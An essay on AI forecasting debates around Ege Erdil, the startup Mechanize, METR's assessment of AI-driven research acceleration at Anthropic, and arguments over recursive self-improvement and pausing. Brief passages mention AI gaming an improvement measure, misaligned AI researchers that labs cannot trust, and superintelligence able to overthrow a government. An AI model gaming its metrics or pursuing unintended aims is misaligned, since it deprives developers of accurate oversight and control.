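Erdil's reply to Patel about METR is still partly persuasive. Programmers can often check code automatically by running tests, and they have published enormous amounts of finished work. Salespeople and managers leave far less for a model to learn from. Progress in software therefore shows that AI can learn agency where it has good data and quick feedback, but it is weaker evidence about how soon AI will learn the rest of remote work.

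Erdil had said in advance that he would revise his forecast if AI suddenly became good at *Pokémon* games for which it had no guide, and that this would change his view more than revenue growth would. Besiroglu suggested having AI finish a newly released computer game it had never seen. Games like these have no published solutions to copy, so they come closer to testing whether agency carries over to unfamiliar situations.

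### Mechanize

Erdil believed the main thing missing was data. He told Barnett there was a better than 80% chance that a trillion tokens (word fragments) of models planning and carrying out work could easily supply the agency existing models lacked. Nobody had such data, and he didn't know how expensive it would be to produce. Barnett suggested recording people at work to get models started, then letting the models practise and training them on their successful attempts.

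On 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, with the stated aim of achieving "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. They noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, and bet that most of AI's value would come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". When Patel published the interview, he disclosed that he was an investor in Mechanize.

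The company's main planned product was training environments, simulated workplaces or tasks where an AI model practises. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the founders chose software development as their first target.

They also wanted to cover work with other people, interruptions that force a change of plan, and long tasks without clear criteria for success. These are the abilities Erdil thought AI lacked, but they are also the hardest to grade automatically. It is much easier for a program to check whether code runs than whether a manager handled a dispute well.

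### The first reactions

Many people who worried about AI thought the company would speed up a dangerous change. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whom Mowshowitz quoted, expected that automating most work would be a huge loss for most people and would contribute to runaway AI progress. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought it reckless to automate the economy without a plan to stop people from gradually losing their influence over it. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

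In *Jeroen W's Shortform*, Jeroen W compared Mechanize to Anthropic, saying that both had founders with ties to effective altruism and might end up making AI more capable and more dangerous. He asked Mechanize's founders to explain in writing why they thought the risk was low. When the company turned to software engineering, Chris Leong called the move even more irresponsible and said it was harder to defend than the founders' earlier account of how their work would benefit the world.

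Barnett replied to Leong that he thought a software-only singularity, in which AI very quickly improves its own software, was unlikely. He therefore expected no extremely large gains from automating programming beyond its share of white-collar wages. Even if he was wrong, he expected faster AI progress to be good on balance, because it would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. The first part of this answer depends on the founders' forecasts being right, and Erdil gave about a 10% chance that AI software progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without much more hardware. The second depends on how much weight to give a possible catastrophe that is hard to predict.

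Besiroglu said that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI couldn't fill. That is difficult to reconcile with Mechanize's hope of automating every role. If wages fell instead, he said, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. But people who own no assets would depend on governments choosing to support them.

The founders later argued in an essay that full automation was coming whatever anyone chose to do. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejected this as determinism and argued that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Even if the founders are right that full automation is inevitable, they could still be responsible for when it arrives. If Mechanize can make it arrive sooner, as they hoped, the dangers would come sooner along with the benefits.

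To Mowshowitz, the company seemed inconsistent with its founders' scepticism. He asked why they expected AI to take decades if it needed only the abilities animals have, and why they would then start a company to collect the data that would supply those abilities. The founders' case for Mechanize partly answers this. They thought AI's weaknesses were keeping most of its economic value out of reach, which made those weaknesses worth working on. A median of 2045 is also no reason to wait, because it already assumes that many companies will work on the problem in the meantime. Mowshowitz accepted that the plan made sense given the founders' beliefs, including the belief that AGI was far away, but he thought those beliefs were wrong.

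The launch also caused trouble for Epoch. TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) reports that an Epoch director joked on X about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday. Another user took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to the development of more capable AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found it jarring that people known for doing AI evaluation as a public good were now using that work to speed up AI.

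Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, agreed, saying they had never seemed opposed to faster progress. Ngo conceded that they were a less central example than he had thought, but said they had still benefited from the community. Habryka, who had moderated the 2023 dialogue, maintained that they had clearly presented safety as a priority, and cited a statement by Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, about taking AI risks seriously.

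Besiroglu's answer concerned the founders' loyalties and didn't settle whether Epoch could remain a neutral source of research while its staff left to sell training data to the companies it studied. Barnett had already left Epoch by the launch, but Erdil said he and Besiroglu would stay for "another month or so".

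## The November 2026 forecast of 2040

In early August 2026, when Mechanize was less than 16 months old, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating to license the startup's technology and hire some of its staff. Four people familiar with the talks put the deal's value at more than $1.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Mechanize had about 35 people, as Dina (2026) notes in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Investors had valued it at $500 million earlier in the year. Both companies declined to comment, according to ifeng's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

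In September Business Insider reported that Google had completed the hiring deal, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August. The $1.5 billion figure still comes only from anonymous sources who spoke during the negotiations.

### The discussion with Kokotajlo

On 27 November Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, appeared on Patel's podcast with Kokotajlo, three years after their written exchange. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040 but doesn't define the term. His April 2025 forecast of 2045 covered only remote jobs. If full automation means remote work, he had moved his date five years closer. If it includes physical work, he had moved it further, because physical work also needs capable robots.

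Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about the next few years. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the transcript, Erdil gives 10% to 20% for a software-only singularity in the next three years. That period is longer, and the event is narrower because AI could also overtake human experts with the help of many more chips.

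If full automation would soon follow an intelligence explosion, the choice of figure affects how Erdil's yearly probability must change for the median to be 2040. With a 20% chance before 2029, it would be about 10% until then and fall to about 4% afterwards. With a 10% chance over three years, it would start under 4% and rise to nearly 6%. Only the first figure implies that Erdil thinks the next two years are unusually likely to bring full automation.

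Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that a company would fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 as the main alternatives. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot. If he gave 75% to automation by the end of 2028 and 70% to a large acceleration soon after it, the probability of both would be about 53%. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which is a slightly stronger claim.

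### How the software loop works

Erdil said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about the software-only singularity. In this scenario, a lab has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from data that AI generates. Its AI finds a more efficient way to train or run AI. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, who find the next improvement sooner. Erdil's version requires this to continue through many factors of ten, until something like ten years of progress takes six months.

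Whether the loop speeds up depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, they will finish it in three quarters of the time the last one took. If it needs 2.5 times as much, they will take a quarter longer.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and in this scenario the number of chips doesn't grow. If researchers and experiments matter equally, so that each has an exponent of 0.5, doubling only the researchers raises research output by about 41%. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

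| Case | Research needed for each new doubling | Research output after each doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder slowly | 1.5 times the last | 2 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Ideas get harder quickly | 2.5 times the last | 2 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |
| Ideas get harder slowly, but experiments are scarce | 1.5 times the last | 1.41 times as much | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 |

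A shortage of experiments is enough to turn the accelerating case into one that slows down. The shortage might matter less if better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs. But a lab may use much of the freed compute to test larger models, because some methods work only at small scale.

Even in the accelerating case, the first seven doublings of software efficiency take about three and a half years. The next ten take six months. If one doubling a year is normal, this is the ten years of progress in six months that Erdil described. By then, software would be about 130,000 times as efficient as at the start. Reaching that speed would require returns to stay favourable through all 17 doublings.

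Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate for the US economy is much less favourable, with a gain of about 25% from doubling research effort. With returns like those, each doubling of technology would need nearly nine times as much research as the last. AI software has improved far faster than technology in general, but the effort put into it has also grown far faster, so its rapid progress doesn't by itself show that its returns are better.

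Erdil has nevertheless become much less sceptical of the loop. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance of a tenfold software speed-up within a decade, which comes to about 3% over three years if spread evenly. His new figure is three to six times that 3%, for an acceleration that sounds even more extreme. His view of the near term has changed more than the move from 2045 to 2040 suggests.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

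The best public evidence on whether such a loop has begun comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

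Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 1.9-times increase on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought this might mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

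Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR's finding is strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence for a software-only singularity, because Anthropic's stock of chips was growing throughout. A feedback loop in its early stages would double the pace, but so would a single large gain from automating programming.

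### The forecasts that changed in November

Kokotajlo and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project treated METR's finding as a major reason to expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They all now think that if companies don't deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

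They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Erdil's last published median for the similar remote-work milestone was 2045.

Their figure of 1.7 depends on METR's central estimate. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and 80% of the increase was due to AI, the result is about 1.7. If the true increase was only to 1.4, as in METR's comparison across developers, the same calculation gives about 1.3. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as a possible figure for May 2026, so 1.3 in November would be a much smaller increase than 1.7.

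Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November. They took this as a sign that the model was wrong, but reached no firm conclusion about why. One of their new estimates, February 2027, uses only the runs of that model that match the 1.7 figure, so it depends heavily on unusual runs of a model that had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, and the slowest to mid-2028.

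Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI solved hundreds of important problems mainly by being persistent and combining known ideas. Mathematicians also want new concepts and theories, but an AI lab mostly wants to know whether a method trains better models, so Patel thinks AI's existing strengths could matter even more in AI research.

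Erdil also named Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, as someone he disagreed with. Christiano went further, giving a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could arrive within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He agreed with the direction of the updates but worried that some people were overreacting, and thought they should have made many of these updates months earlier.

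### The case for Erdil's lower odds

Erdil argued briefly in the podcast that the evidence wasn't sufficient to give the loop a high probability. The easiest way to defend his position is to point to the cost of experiments. A computer can check a mathematical proof for almost nothing, but a lab can check a new training method only by training models with it. Having a thousand times as many ideas is much less useful if the lab can afford to test only twice as many.

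In a discussion of Anthropic's programming gains prompted by a post from Thomas Kwa, one commenter considered a case where half of the original working time goes to something other than code. If that other work is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast programming can at most double output, so a 1.7-fold speed-up would be close to the maximum. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year is evidence against a limit that close, but it covers only a small part of the path to a 130,000-fold improvement.

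Cindy Wu, replying to Patel's essay on X, argued that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that AI can improve without gaming it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel answers that labs already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also describes a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the initial training of language models since 2019 than better model designs did. The main gains came from filtering data and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This finding weakens the idea that a fixed supply of human data would stop recursive self-improvement. It does less to address the shortage of chips, because labs also have to train models on new data to test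 it.

The podcast discussion also covered the idea that misalignment, meaning AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, would slow the loop. A lab that couldn't trust its AI researchers would need people to check their work. Erdil and Besiroglu had made a similar argument about the whole economy in 2023.

These arguments make a probability well below 50% reasonable, but they don't support a particular number. Nobody has measured what happens to AI research when the number of capable researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same.

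### Whether to pause

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. The episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", fits his position, though the quotation has no named speaker. A pause needs political support, and governments may use it badly or end it early if they don't yet understand why it matters.

Waiting would be risky if the loop did take off, because the clearest evidence would arrive when there was least time to act on it. In the accelerating example above, the first doubling takes a year and the tenth less than a month. Christiano wants labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the system during an intelligence explosion, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Lifland and colleagues share the worry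 about theft and favour a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. So the case for pausing later depends on whether a pause would still be possible then.

Erdil now works for a company that a pause would directly affect, but he doubted a rapid software takeoff long before he joined it.

Patel had expected a debate, but the two men agreed on much more than he thought they would. They didn't regard 20% and 50% as hugely different, because either probability is high enough to require a serious plan, and they thought nobody had one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. They disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people if the systems greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice.

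### Erdil's predictions for 2027

Patel reports two predictions from Erdil for 2027: that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and that it will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Patel's summary gives no probabilities for these predictions and no rules for judging them. The tests below are one fair way to judge them.

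| Prediction | What would count as a hit by the end of 2027 | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| AI can beat any game on Steam | One general model finishes every game in a large random sample, including new releases, using only the screen and normal controls | Developers train a separate system for each game, or give the model a guide |
| Robots can fold laundry at about human speed | A robot folds a mixed basket of unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar room, without help, in at most one and a half times an ordinary adult's time | A rehearsed demonstration, a speeded-up video or a robot under remote control |

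Many games on Steam have no ending, so the judges would have to exclude them or set targets for them in advance. They should also record how long the model plays. A model that needs thousands of hours to finish each game could satisfy the 2027 prediction and still fail Erdil's 2023 test, which allowed about an hour to become decent at a new kind of game.

In 2025 Erdil said that success at unfamiliar *Pokémon* games would be a reason to revise his forecast. He now expects AI to do something at least as hard within about a year, so his 2040 median should already take most of that success into account. For example, if he gives the Steam prediction an 80% chance, and its success would raise his probability of full automation by 2035 by 2 percentage points, its failure should lower that probability by 8 points.
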